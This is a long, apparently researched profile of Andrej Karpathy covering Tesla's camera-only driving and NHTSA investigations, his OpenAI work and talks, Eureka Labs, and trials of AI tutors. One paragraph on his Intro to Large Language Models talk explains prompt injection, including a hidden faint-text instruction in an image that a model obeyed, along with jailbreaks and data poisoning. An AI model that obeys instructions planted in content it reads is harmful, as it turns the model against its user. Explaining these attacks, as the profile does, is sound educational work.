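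Elluswamy's planner used the vision system's output to decide what the car should do. It tested thousands of possible manoeuvres with simple physics, picked one that was safe and comfortable, and then smoothed the path. It also ran the same calculations for other vehicles to predict their moves. In 2021 the planner was still mostly conventional programming, although Software 2.0 had largely taken over the vision system. A neural network to guide the planner's search was in development, and in a parking demonstration it cut the number of steps the search had to examine from 400,000 to 288.

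Tesla has since extended the approach to the driving itself. According to a profile on the page for his *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (2022), Elluswamy more recently described Full Self-Driving as one "end-to-end" neural network, meaning that training shapes the whole process from the camera images to the car's movements. In early 2026 he said Tesla was running robotaxis in Austin, Texas, without safety drivers.

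## Did Tesla's camera-only approach work, and why did he leave?

Tesla now runs driverless taxis that rely on cameras alone, so the approach works at least on slow city streets. But the service arrived years later than Musk promised, and there is far less evidence of its safety than there is for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. US regulators are still investigating whether Tesla's cameras fail dangerously in glare, fog and dust.

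### Why Tesla dropped radar

Until May 2021, new Teslas had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. The radar measured distance and speed directly from radio echoes. At CVPR that June, Karpathy defended removing it with recordings in which radar had given the car wrong information.

In one, the car ahead braked hard, and the radar lost it and found it again several times, which made the Tesla brake jerkily. In another, a Tesla slowed down for a bridge. InsideEVs explains that radar has poor vertical resolution, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it. Manhole covers cause similar trouble, and *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, adds that their echo can be stronger than that of the car in front. Software can ignore echoes from things that aren't moving, but then it may also ignore a stopped lorry.

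The camera-only system handled Karpathy's examples well. The chip-design company Cadence pointed out in its blog post on the talk that Tesla was unlikely to show examples the system handled badly. The recordings prove that radar could do harm, but not that the harm outweighed its benefits.

Karpathy also quoted a tweet by Musk: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose the cameras miss one hazard in 1,000, the radar misses one in 20, and the misses are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a hazard misses only one in 20,000, but it also brakes for every false alarm. If the cameras produce one every 10,000 miles and the radar one every 100, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 99 miles. A car that brakes only when both sensors report a hazard has almost no false alarms, but misses about one hazard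 in 20. Good software can do better than either rule, for instance by relying more on the radar in fog, but engineers have to build and test it.

That work was part of Karpathy's later argument. In an interview after he left Tesla, he said that extra sensors cost money, complicate the software and data pipelines, and add risk to manufacturing and the supply chain, according to *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*. The article describes him as Musk's "go-to guy" for backing up the reasoning. It is unclear how much he shaped the decision itself. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of it, but he overruled them, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

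### The case for more sensors

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* notes that lidar gives a car three-dimensional measurements immediately, whereas cameras need a lot of training to judge depth. Jacobs writes in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start* that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox combine cameras, radar and lidar for redundancy and range. The sensors fail for different reasons. Low sun doesn't affect radar, but it can blind several cameras at once, so adding another camera helps little.

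Tesla's supporters reply that cheap sensors let it collect more data. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, told IEEE Spectrum in *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect video from all of them. Its rivals had smaller fleets, driven by employees.

In messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek and a persistent critic, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar existed, and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Lambert named some high-resolution radars that did exist, and Musk did not answer. The radar Tesla removed was crude, so Karpathy's recordings are weak evidence against the better radars available now and no evidence against lidar.

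### What the regulator found

Complaints about false braking began to rise in November 2021, a few months after Tesla removed radar, which was supposed to reduce the problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation covering 695,000 cars in February 2022. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds on a clear highway, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

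NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation*, which closed the case in June 2026, counts about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. Some of Tesla's data fitted the timing of the switch to cameras. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and complaints later fell to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity had driven some of the complaints, so the fall may exaggerate the improvement. Still, it looks as if the camera system had many false alarms of its own at first and Tesla removed most of them.

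NHTSA opened a more serious investigation on 13 August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents. It started with 11 such crashes since 2018. Nearly all Teslas on the road in those years had radar, which evidently didn't prevent the crashes. The agency upgraded the case on 8 June 2022, as NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) records.

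NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update, and NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough. The cars in the original investigation had failed both to keep drivers attentive and to recognise parked fire engines, which are separate problems, and NHTSA's main finding concerned the first.

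The investigation most relevant to the radar decision started in October 2024. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable software, which still needs a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. When Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer work properly. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all.

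AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said only that the update "may have affected" three. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case, which now covers 3.2 million cars and could lead to a recall.

In July NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), calls the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek takes the title as a sign that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards the cameras missed. That may be right, but the document isn't public, and NHTSA has not established that the old radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

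Other investigations concern FSD's driving decisions more than what its cameras can detect. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, such as by running red lights or turning into the wrong lane. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A year later a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed freeway in California and seriously injured two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) appeared.

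### Promises, and the position in late 2026

Musk said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by 2018 and there would be a million robotaxis by mid-2020. Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025. Late that year, Jacobs counted about 30 cars there, still with human monitors on board. Tesla started driverless rides in January 2026.

Musk had promised owners of older Teslas that their cars would drive without supervision. In April 2026 he admitted that cars with Hardware 3, the in-car computer for which Karpathy's team built its networks, would never do so, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). FSD now has about 1.7 million paying customers, who still have to watch the road.

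The newest figures for the driverless services come from five sources. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) summarises Tesla's first safety report, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) summarises Waymo's latest. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) gives the Texas registrations. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* give the numbers of markets.

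| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with nobody at the wheel | 3.1 million (22 January to 18 October 2026) | 271.3 million (to the end of June 2026) |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cars registered for driverless use in Texas, 17 November 2026 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| Markets | 8, including the Bay Area, where a safety driver is still on board | 15 |

Both companies reported their own safety figures. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and its own cars' rate 82% lower. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the 3.1 million miles its cars drove. If that estimate is fair, luck alone is very unlikely to explain why Tesla had none. But a fleet as safe as Waymo's would average about two injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in eight. Tesla's record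 therefore doesn't show that its cars are safer than Waymo's, or even as safe.

Tesla's miles were also easier. Its driverless cars keep to slow streets and car parks, not highways, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The median speed just before the 43 crashes in the federal robotaxi file was one mile an hour. Tesla's count also leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor.

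Waymo's cars have more sensors than Tesla's but still make mistakes. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways after three drove into a construction zone and, a day later, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. Better distance measurements don't help much when a car doesn't understand what the police are doing. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, as Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports.

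The crash trend for the supervised system is worrying. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes in which airbags went off while Tesla's driver assistance was in use, from January to September 2026. Such crashes rose 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere from a year earlier, while the number of paying FSD customers rose by about 67% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. But customer growth doesn't measure growth in miles driven, and more of the driving now takes place in cities, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether FSD has become less safe.

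### What belongs to Karpathy's time

Karpathy left in July 2022, so he deserves neither credit nor blame for most of this. During his time there, Tesla removed radar, introduced its first camera-only networks, and made the first fixes for the phantom braking that followed. The original software for detecting blinded cameras also dates from then, though nothing public shows that his team wrote it. The warnings that NHTSA found inadequate were already in use, but keeping drivers attentive was not part of the vision work he described.

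Tesla's driverless service runs on the end-to-end network that Elluswamy described, which has replaced the separate vision system and planner of 2021. Tesla has kept the strategy of using cheap cameras and data from customers' cars, without detailed maps. The 2026 results are some evidence that the strategy was sound, but they can't show how good the 2022 system was.

### The march of nines

In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken a decade. Karpathy objected that self-driving wasn't finished. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo had taken him on a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and he had thought the problem was nearly solved. He now says he is "very unimpressed by demos".

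His explanation for the delay is what he calls the march of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. If *p* is the chance of failure and *c* the work needed for one nine, then the total is:

$$W = c \cdot \log_{10}\frac{1}{p}$$

Out of 10,000 drives, 1,000 go wrong at one nine of reliability (90%), 100 at two nines, 10 at three and one at four. Each nine takes the same amount of work, but the second prevents 900 failures, the third 90 and the fourth only 9. A demo needs only the first nine, so it is little help in estimating how much work remains.

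Karpathy offered no measurements for the rule, and there is reason to expect later nines to be harder, because failures become rarer. To record 1,000 examples of a failure that happens once in 100 drives, a company needs about 100,000 drives. If the failure happens once in 1,000 drives, it needs about a million. The effort can stay constant only if data collection grows tenfold with every nine, and a fleet of millions of customers' cars helps with that.

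He guessed that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. Patel's figure for human drivers was one mistake every 400,000 miles. If a drive is ten miles long, that is one in 40,000 drives, or 4.6 nines. If Tesla had one nine in 2017, it would have had three or four when Karpathy left, and needed another one to four years at the same pace to match human drivers. Counting by the mile instead of the drive gives people 5.6 nines and raises the estimate to roughly three to six and a half years. The rule helps explain why self-driving keeps seeming close, but it is a poor way to predict when self-driving will arrive, because Karpathy specified neither the unit nor the starting point.

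In the same interview, he said that Waymo had very few cars, that they weren't economical, and that remote staff were more involved than passengers might think. He admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, but he thought Tesla had "the more scalable strategy".

Karpathy was judging his own former team, and his description of Waymo is out of date, since Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026. His doubts about cost have held up better. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Tesla's registered Texas fleet grew from 739 cars to 1,507 between 9 October and 17 November 2026. Registered cars aren't necessarily carrying anyone, but Karpathy had this kind of growth in mind. It is still unclear whether Tesla's cars are safe enough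 to use at that scale and on highways.

### The departure

In late March 2022, after almost five years at Tesla, Karpathy announced on Twitter that he was taking time off to rest and travel. He also wanted to sharpen his technical skills and train some neural networks, and he wrote as though he expected to come back. On 13 July he announced that he was leaving. He called it a difficult decision, praised the Autopilot team, and said he had no concrete plans beyond spending more time on technical AI work, open source and education. Musk thanked him publicly and said it had been an honour to work with him.

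Karpathy left five weeks after NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation and two weeks after Tesla laid off about 200 people, many of them data labellers, from its office in San Mateo, California. Reporters noted that Autopilot was losing its best-known engineer and that Tesla still had not delivered full autonomy. Neither Karpathy nor Musk said that the investigation, the layoffs or the dispute over radar had anything to do with his departure, and no public evidence shows that they did.

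Karpathy explained his departure more fully that October on Lex Fridman's podcast, in an episode Teslarati covered. He said his job had gradually become managerial, filled with meetings and organisational decisions. He thought he was reasonably good at it but didn't enjoy it, and he wanted to return to technical work. He spoke warmly of Tesla and didn't rule out going back. This is his own account, given while he was still on good terms with Musk, but it is consistent with what he did next.

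In August 2022, a month after resigning, he posted the first lecture of *Neural Networks: Zero to Hero*, a free YouTube series. In that lecture, which runs nearly two and a half hours, he built micrograd, his miniature backpropagation program, from scratch. In later lectures he wrote small language models that invent names one letter at a time, starting with one that counts how often each letter follows another. By January 2023 he had reached the transformer, and he spent two hours building a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and explaining every line.

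## Why did he return to OpenAI in 2023 and leave a year later?

Karpathy explained both moves in short, cheerful posts and has added little since. He said that he returned because OpenAI's work inspired him, and that he left a year later to work on personal projects. Far less is publicly known about what he did at OpenAI that year than about his years at Tesla. His most visible work of 2023 was a pair of talks on how language models are made and used.

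### The return

Karpathy announced his return on Twitter on 9 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that he was "very inspired by the impact of their work" and had benefited from it himself, according to Analytics Drift's *Former Tesla AI Director Andrej Karpathy rejoins OpenAI*.

This fits what he had told Fridman in October about wanting to get back to technical work. He had spent part of the winter training GPTs on his own. In January he released nanoGPT, about 600 lines of Python for training medium-sized GPTs, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Five days before the announcement, Karpathy reported that he had made nanoGPT about 25% faster by raising its vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 50,304. The 47 extra tokens never occur in text, but GPUs handle the new size more efficiently because it is a multiple of 64.

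Electrek noted that Karpathy had said a few months earlier that he would consider returning to Tesla. It also reported that Musk quickly unfollowed him on Twitter after the news. Musk had once hired Karpathy from OpenAI, and had cited a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work when he left OpenAI's board in 2018.

### Midtraining and synthetic data

Karpathy writes on his website that he "built a new team working on midtraining and synthetic data generation". In an older version of the site, he summarized his year back at OpenAI differently: "Built a small team, improved GPT-4 on ChatGPT." The two descriptions are compatible, since midtraining and synthetic data are both ways to improve a model. OpenAI published little about the team, so we don't know how much GPT-4 improved or how much Karpathy contributed.

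Midtraining comes between pretraining and the final tuning that turns a model into an assistant. The model usually still learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller body of text that the developers have selected. The loss for both stages can be written as:

$$L(w) = \sum_k \alpha_k \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[-\log p_w(x)\big]$$

Here $D_k$ is a source of text, such as web pages or maths solutions, $\alpha_k$ is its share of the training data, and $p_w(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights *w* assigns to text *x*. Between pretraining and midtraining, developers change the shares and often add new sources.

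Suppose developers want a model to be better at maths, and worked solutions make up 0.01% of its 10 trillion pretraining tokens, or 1 billion tokens. If midtraining uses 100 billion tokens and 20% of them are worked solutions, the model trains on another 20 billion tokens of maths, using about a hundredth of the computation that pretraining took. The other 80% stays varied because a network tends to get worse at things missing from its recent training data.

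But in this example the developers found only 1 billion tokens of worked solutions. They could repeat those 20 times, though the model would learn less from each repetition. Alternatively, they could use synthetic data, which a model or another program produces.

For instance, a program can write any number of problems like "A train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" and calculate the answers. A language model then writes ten solutions to each problem, with its reasoning. If three of the ten give 16:15, the developers keep only those three. The model was right only 30% of the time, but every solution in the new training set ends with the right answer. A model can improve by training on its own output in this way because the check adds information that the model didn't reliably have.

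The method works less well for essays or advice, where no program can calculate the right answer. Even in maths, bad reasoning sometimes leads to a correct result and passes the check. Repetition is another problem. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that ChatGPT only has about three jokes. Any one might be fine as a training example, but a million samples would contain little variety.

Tesla had used a similar idea when large, slow networks in its data centre labelled recordings for the smaller network in the car. It is not public whether Karpathy's team at OpenAI worked in the ways described here. According to The Hindu, The Information reported when he left that he had been building an AI assistant with Bob McGrew, OpenAI's research chief. The assistant may have been the purpose of the data work or a separate project.

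### *State of GPT*

Karpathy was more forthcoming about how companies in general trained their models. In *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May 2023, he explained the process behind assistants like ChatGPT in four stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The result of this stage is a base model, which only continues documents. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, as if completing a list.
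2. **Supervised finetuning.** Contractors write good answers to tens of thousands of prompts, and the model trains on them, again by predicting the next token. It now tends to answer questions.
3. **Reward modelling.** The model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant answers many more prompts and the reward model scores the results. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

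Pretraining takes thousands of GPUs and can last months, while the later stages take hours or days, according to *State of GPT* (2023), a set of notes posted the same day. Karpathy also warned against judging a model by its number of weights alone. Meta's LLaMA was a better model than OpenAI's older GPT-3, though it had at most 65 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Meta trained the largest versions of LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion.

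The reward model needs a way to turn rankings into scores. In the usual method, if answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose B, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

Karpathy suggested that rankings might help more than further written examples because judging is easier than writing. A contractor may struggle to write a good haiku about paper clips but can easily pick the best of several. The argument is plausible for haiku but weaker for a long proof or a large program, where a reader may prefer an answer that only looks right.

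The talk's four stages do not include midtraining, which Karpathy's website now lists as his team's work at OpenAI. He told the audience that the recipe was "very new and still rapidly evolving" and illustrated it with Meta's published data, so the talk is not a guide to what OpenAI was doing internally.

In the second half he gave advice on using the models. An LLM does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it is more likely to solve a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps than if it answers at once. He recommended using LLMs for low-stakes work with a person checking the results, and preferred assistants that make suggestions over agents that act on their own.

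### The LLM as an operating system

Karpathy's second talk was for people with no technical background. He gave it at a security conference, where nobody recorded it, and then recorded an hour-long version in a hotel room over Thanksgiving. He posted it on YouTube as *Intro to Large Language Models* in November 2023.

He began by explaining that a model can fit in two files. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released that summer, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, so the file that holds them is 140 gigabytes. The other file is the program that runs the network, which can be written in about 500 lines of C. A laptop with both files can produce text without an internet connection.

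Making the 140-gigabyte file is the expensive part. In the slides, Karpathy says it takes about 10 terabytes of text, 6,000 GPUs for 12 days and $2 million. That is 1.7 million GPU-hours at a little under $1.20 each. He compared the process to compressing the internet, since the weights take up about a seventieth of the space of the text. Unlike a zip file, the weights don't preserve the original exactly. The model produces text that resembles its training documents but may contain invented details, such as a product number.

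Karpathy called this dreaming. That December he wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do", and that people use the word only when the result is false. He was right about the mechanism, because the model picks likely tokens whether the result is true or false. That doesn't rule out reducing the false results, and he went on to distinguish the bare model from an assistant, which can look things up.

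The talk's best-known idea is that an LLM is becoming the centre of a new kind of operating system. In September he had written that treating LLMs as chatbots was like treating early computers as calculators. In the talk, he compared the model to the kernel, the core program that coordinates everything else in a computer. He compared its context window, the text it can take in at one time, to working memory, and the web and stored files to a disk. The model can also use other software. In his demonstration, ChatGPT searched for a company's funding rounds, used a calculator to estimate missing figures and wrote Python code to draw a chart.

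The comparison fails on security, because an ordinary operating system has firm rules about what each program may do. An LLM receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence on the page can work as a command. Willison named this attack "prompt injection" in 2022. Karpathy showed a picture that looked blank but contained an instruction in faint text to advertise a sale, which the model followed. He also covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and data poisoning, in which someone plants text for future models to learn from.

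The older copy of Karpathy's website has a paragraph stating that he belongs to the "Order of the Unicorn" and commands unicorn magic. It was presumably a joke to see which language models would repeat it.

### The week Altman was fired

Karpathy posted the video at the end of a chaotic week for OpenAI. On Friday 17 November the board had dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications". By Monday, 505 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*. One of them was Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal. Fortune (2023) cited a Bloomberg report that he and Altman had disagreed over how fast to turn the technology into products. Altman was back as chief executive within five days.

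It is hard to establish whether Karpathy supported Altman. Hindustan Times' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*, a profile from May 2026, says he "publicly backed Altman" but quotes no post of his. Outlook Business' *Former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced on X that he has officially* makes the same claim in similar words, so the two may not be independent. McGrew is among the first twelve names on the staff letter and Karpathy isn't, but this proves little because hundreds of others signed below them. Karpathy may well have supported Altman, as most of the staff did, but two brief remarks made two and a half years later are weak evidence for it.

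### The second departure

Karpathy left OpenAI on Monday 12 February 2024. The Information broke the news, and he confirmed it the next day. "First of all nothing 'happened'," he wrote, and he denied that any "particular event, issue or drama" had caused it (Gizmodo, 2024). He invited people to keep sending him their conspiracy theories, which he found entertaining. He also praised the team and OpenAI's "very exciting" roadmap (Storyboard18). An OpenAI spokesperson said that a senior researcher who had worked with him had taken over his duties (McKay, *Andrej Karpathy Leaves OpenAI to Pursue Personal Projects*).

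His plan was to work on his own projects "and see what happens". In the version VentureBeat printed, he added with a winking face that longtime followers might guess what that would look like. On 20 February he published a two-hour lecture on building a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In it he traced several odd weaknesses of LLMs to tokenization. For example, a model may fail to spell a word backwards because it receives the word as one or two tokens, not as letters. In April he released llm.c, which trains GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in a little over 1,000 lines of C.

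Fortune (2026) writes that he left to start Eureka Labs, his education company. That is an inference, because he didn't mention a company in February and announced Eureka Labs only five months later. It's reasonable to guess from the teaching videos that he already wanted to spend his time on education, but he may not have decided to start a business.

He doesn't appear to have given a fuller explanation since. He came closest in the October 2025 interview, when Patel asked why he was working on education and not at an AI lab. Karpathy answered that much of the labs' work felt to him as if it would happen anyway, and he wasn't sure he would make a unique difference there. He was more worried that people would be left behind. This explains why he was still outside the labs in 2025. He may also have had this in mind when he left OpenAI, but he didn't say so.

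Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) dates this departure to "last year", meaning 2025. Mint correctly gives February 2024. He therefore joined Anthropic 27 months after leaving OpenAI, not the year or so that the Bloomberg article implies.

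## What was Eureka Labs meant to be, and what did it produce?

Eureka Labs was Karpathy's attempt to build a school in which human experts design the courses and an AI assistant guides each student through them. In the 22 months before he joined Anthropic, the company did not open its first course, LLM101n, or release an AI assistant. Karpathy did publish free lectures and code in that time, most notably nanochat, which lets anyone train a small version of ChatGPT for about $100.

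### A teacher and an AI assistant

Karpathy announced Eureka Labs on 16 July 2024, five months after leaving OpenAI. Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison copied to his blog, that his earlier projects combining AI and education had been "side quests" and that he was excited to work on them full-time. VentureBeat reported that he also joked that he wanted to build in public "instead of keeping a secret that isn't".

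In its launch statement, Eureka Labs (2024) imagined a student working through excellent physics materials with Richard Feynman, the physicist and celebrated lecturer, helping at every step. Few experts teach that well, and they can't personally tutor eight billion people. The company therefore proposed that a human teacher design each course once and an AI teaching assistant guide any number of students through it. One platform could eventually offer a whole curriculum this way.

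Eureka Labs' first product, LLM101n, was to be an undergraduate-level class in which students train their own AI, similar to a smaller version of the assistant helping them. According to the course outline, *LLM101n*, students would build a "Storyteller" that writes and illustrates little stories. They would start with a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone and finish with a web app similar to ChatGPT, writing everything from scratch in Python, C and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.

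Karpathy wanted the company to support itself while giving away its teaching materials. He expected to earn money from other things, such as cohorts, which are groups of students who take the course together online or in person. This makes some commercial sense, because a video costs almost nothing to copy, while a cohort offers a timetable, classmates and help. The launch statement included no prices.

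### Lessons from a Korean tutor

By October 2025 Karpathy had lowered his expectations for the AI half of the plan. He told Patel that he had been learning Korean, first by himself online, then in a class of about ten, and finally with a private tutor. After a very short conversation, the tutor understood what he knew and didn't know. She then gave him material that was neither too hard nor too easy, and he felt that only his own memory was holding him back. He said that no LLM could do that, "not even close".

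Karpathy concluded that it was "not actually the right time" to build the AI tutor he wanted. ChatGPT was already valuable for learning, but the obvious approach of asking an LLM questions still felt to him "a bit like slop". So he was working on something more conventional, modeled on Starfleet Academy, the elite school for spaceship crews in *Star Trek*. Students would attend full-time and in person, and everyone else would have a lesser digital version, perhaps with an LLM assistant. He planned to hire faculty for other subjects and a small team of human teaching assistants, some of whom AI might later replace.

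Patel remarked that AI played little part in this plan and that its main asset was Karpathy's own talent for explaining. He also expected the company to have trouble finding someone as good in every other field. Karpathy proposed hiring experts, but the company had said that good expert teachers were scarce. An AI assistant would let each teacher reach more students, but Eureka Labs would still have to find a teacher for every subject.

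Karpathy had clearer ideas about the course material. He wanted to build what he calls ramps to knowledge, in which each step depends only on the steps before it. He also thought teachers should let students try to solve a problem before showing them the solution. In his lecture on the transformer, for example, he adds each new part only when the student can see what the simpler model lacks.

His larger purpose was to help prevent a future he feared, like the one in the film *WALL-E*, where people sit idle while machines do everything. He said people will study to earn a living until AI can do nearly all human work. After that, he expects them to study as they now go to the gym, because it is fun and other people admire the results. He was less hopeful that education could keep people in control of AI, and he called that effort "a bit of a losing game" in the long term.

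### Do AI tutors work?

Annette Vee, who directs the English composition programme at the University of Pittsburgh, criticised the idea a few weeks after the launch. In an article that interest.co.nz republished as *AI pioneers want bots to replace human teachers*, she pointed to a century of disappointing teaching machines. In 1924, the inventor Sidney Pressey presented one that used typewriter parts to give students multiple-choice quizzes. Three decades later, the psychologist B. F. Skinner came up with machines that moved on only after a student answered correctly. Students learned little from them and found them boring. Many also lost interest in the online courses of the 2010s, which offered video lectures and quizzes.

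Vee expected AI tutors to have the same problem, because students prefer to connect with other people and take inspiration from them. She also worried about the privacy of students' data, and about a loss of originality if one bot teaches millions. Stephen Downes, in a reply on his education website, called the worry about originality "laughable", arguing that standard curricula already teach everyone the same things. Vee's point about motivation is harder to dismiss, and several large trials have since produced evidence on it.

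Researchers usually report the results of such trials in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores vary among students:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation. If *s* is 15 points and the AI group averages 4.5 points more than the control group, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

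The best evidence for Vee's view comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, one or two of the three grades were randomly chosen to use Khan Academy's maths exercises in daily remedial sessions, with access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which included some maths software. The grades with Khanmigo gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year, about what other research would predict for the same exercises without AI.

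Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. In the second year, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial provides little evidence of how well Khanmigo teaches students who engage with it. But it shows that giving students a tutor isn't enough to get them to use it regularly, even when the software is free and they have time for it every day.

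Results are better when students spend a whole session with the tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an admissions exam for US graduate schools. Each participant took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Scores rose 6.15 percentage points more with an AI tutor than with the videos, or one and a half to two more right answers out of 27. Students with AI tutors gained an average of 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, close enough for the team to call the two equivalent, though it could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

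These results weaken Karpathy's claim that AI tutors were nowhere near good human ones, but they don't refute it. Both the human and AI tutors received a list of the student's mistakes on the first test, so the AI didn't have to find out through conversation what the student knew, the skill that had most impressed Karpathy in his Korean tutor. An hour of exam practice is also much simpler than months of language lessons. Still, one AI tutor that matched the human tutors cost about 7 cents a session, while Northcutt and colleagues put the market rate for a human tutor at $75 an hour.

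The tool's design also matters a great deal. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course with a well-designed class. Students learned about twice as much with the AI, though they were tested immediately afterwards. In a trial led by Hamsa Bastani, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% worse on exams than those who never had it, according to Machine Herald (2026). Students whose version gave only guidance avoided this harm. This fits Karpathy's rule that students should try a problem before they get the solution. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that AI tutoring is most useful when the exercises make students work through their mistakes.

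Tests taken immediately can overstate how much these tools help students learn. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points at first but by only 3.9 points a week later, according to Stanford SCALE. The benefits may also go mostly to the students who need them least, which would conflict with Eureka Labs's aim of making it easy for "anyone to learn anything". The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports that pupils who used Google's Gemini for eight weeks gained 0.258 standard deviations in maths, but the strongest pupils gained most.

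The closest test of Karpathy's combination of teacher and AI is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as practice exams, role-play with simulated clients and tutors that ask guiding questions. The team randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, then compared how much exam scores had changed from earlier years in the two groups. If scores rose by six points in the AI classes and two in the others, for example, the estimated effect would be four points.

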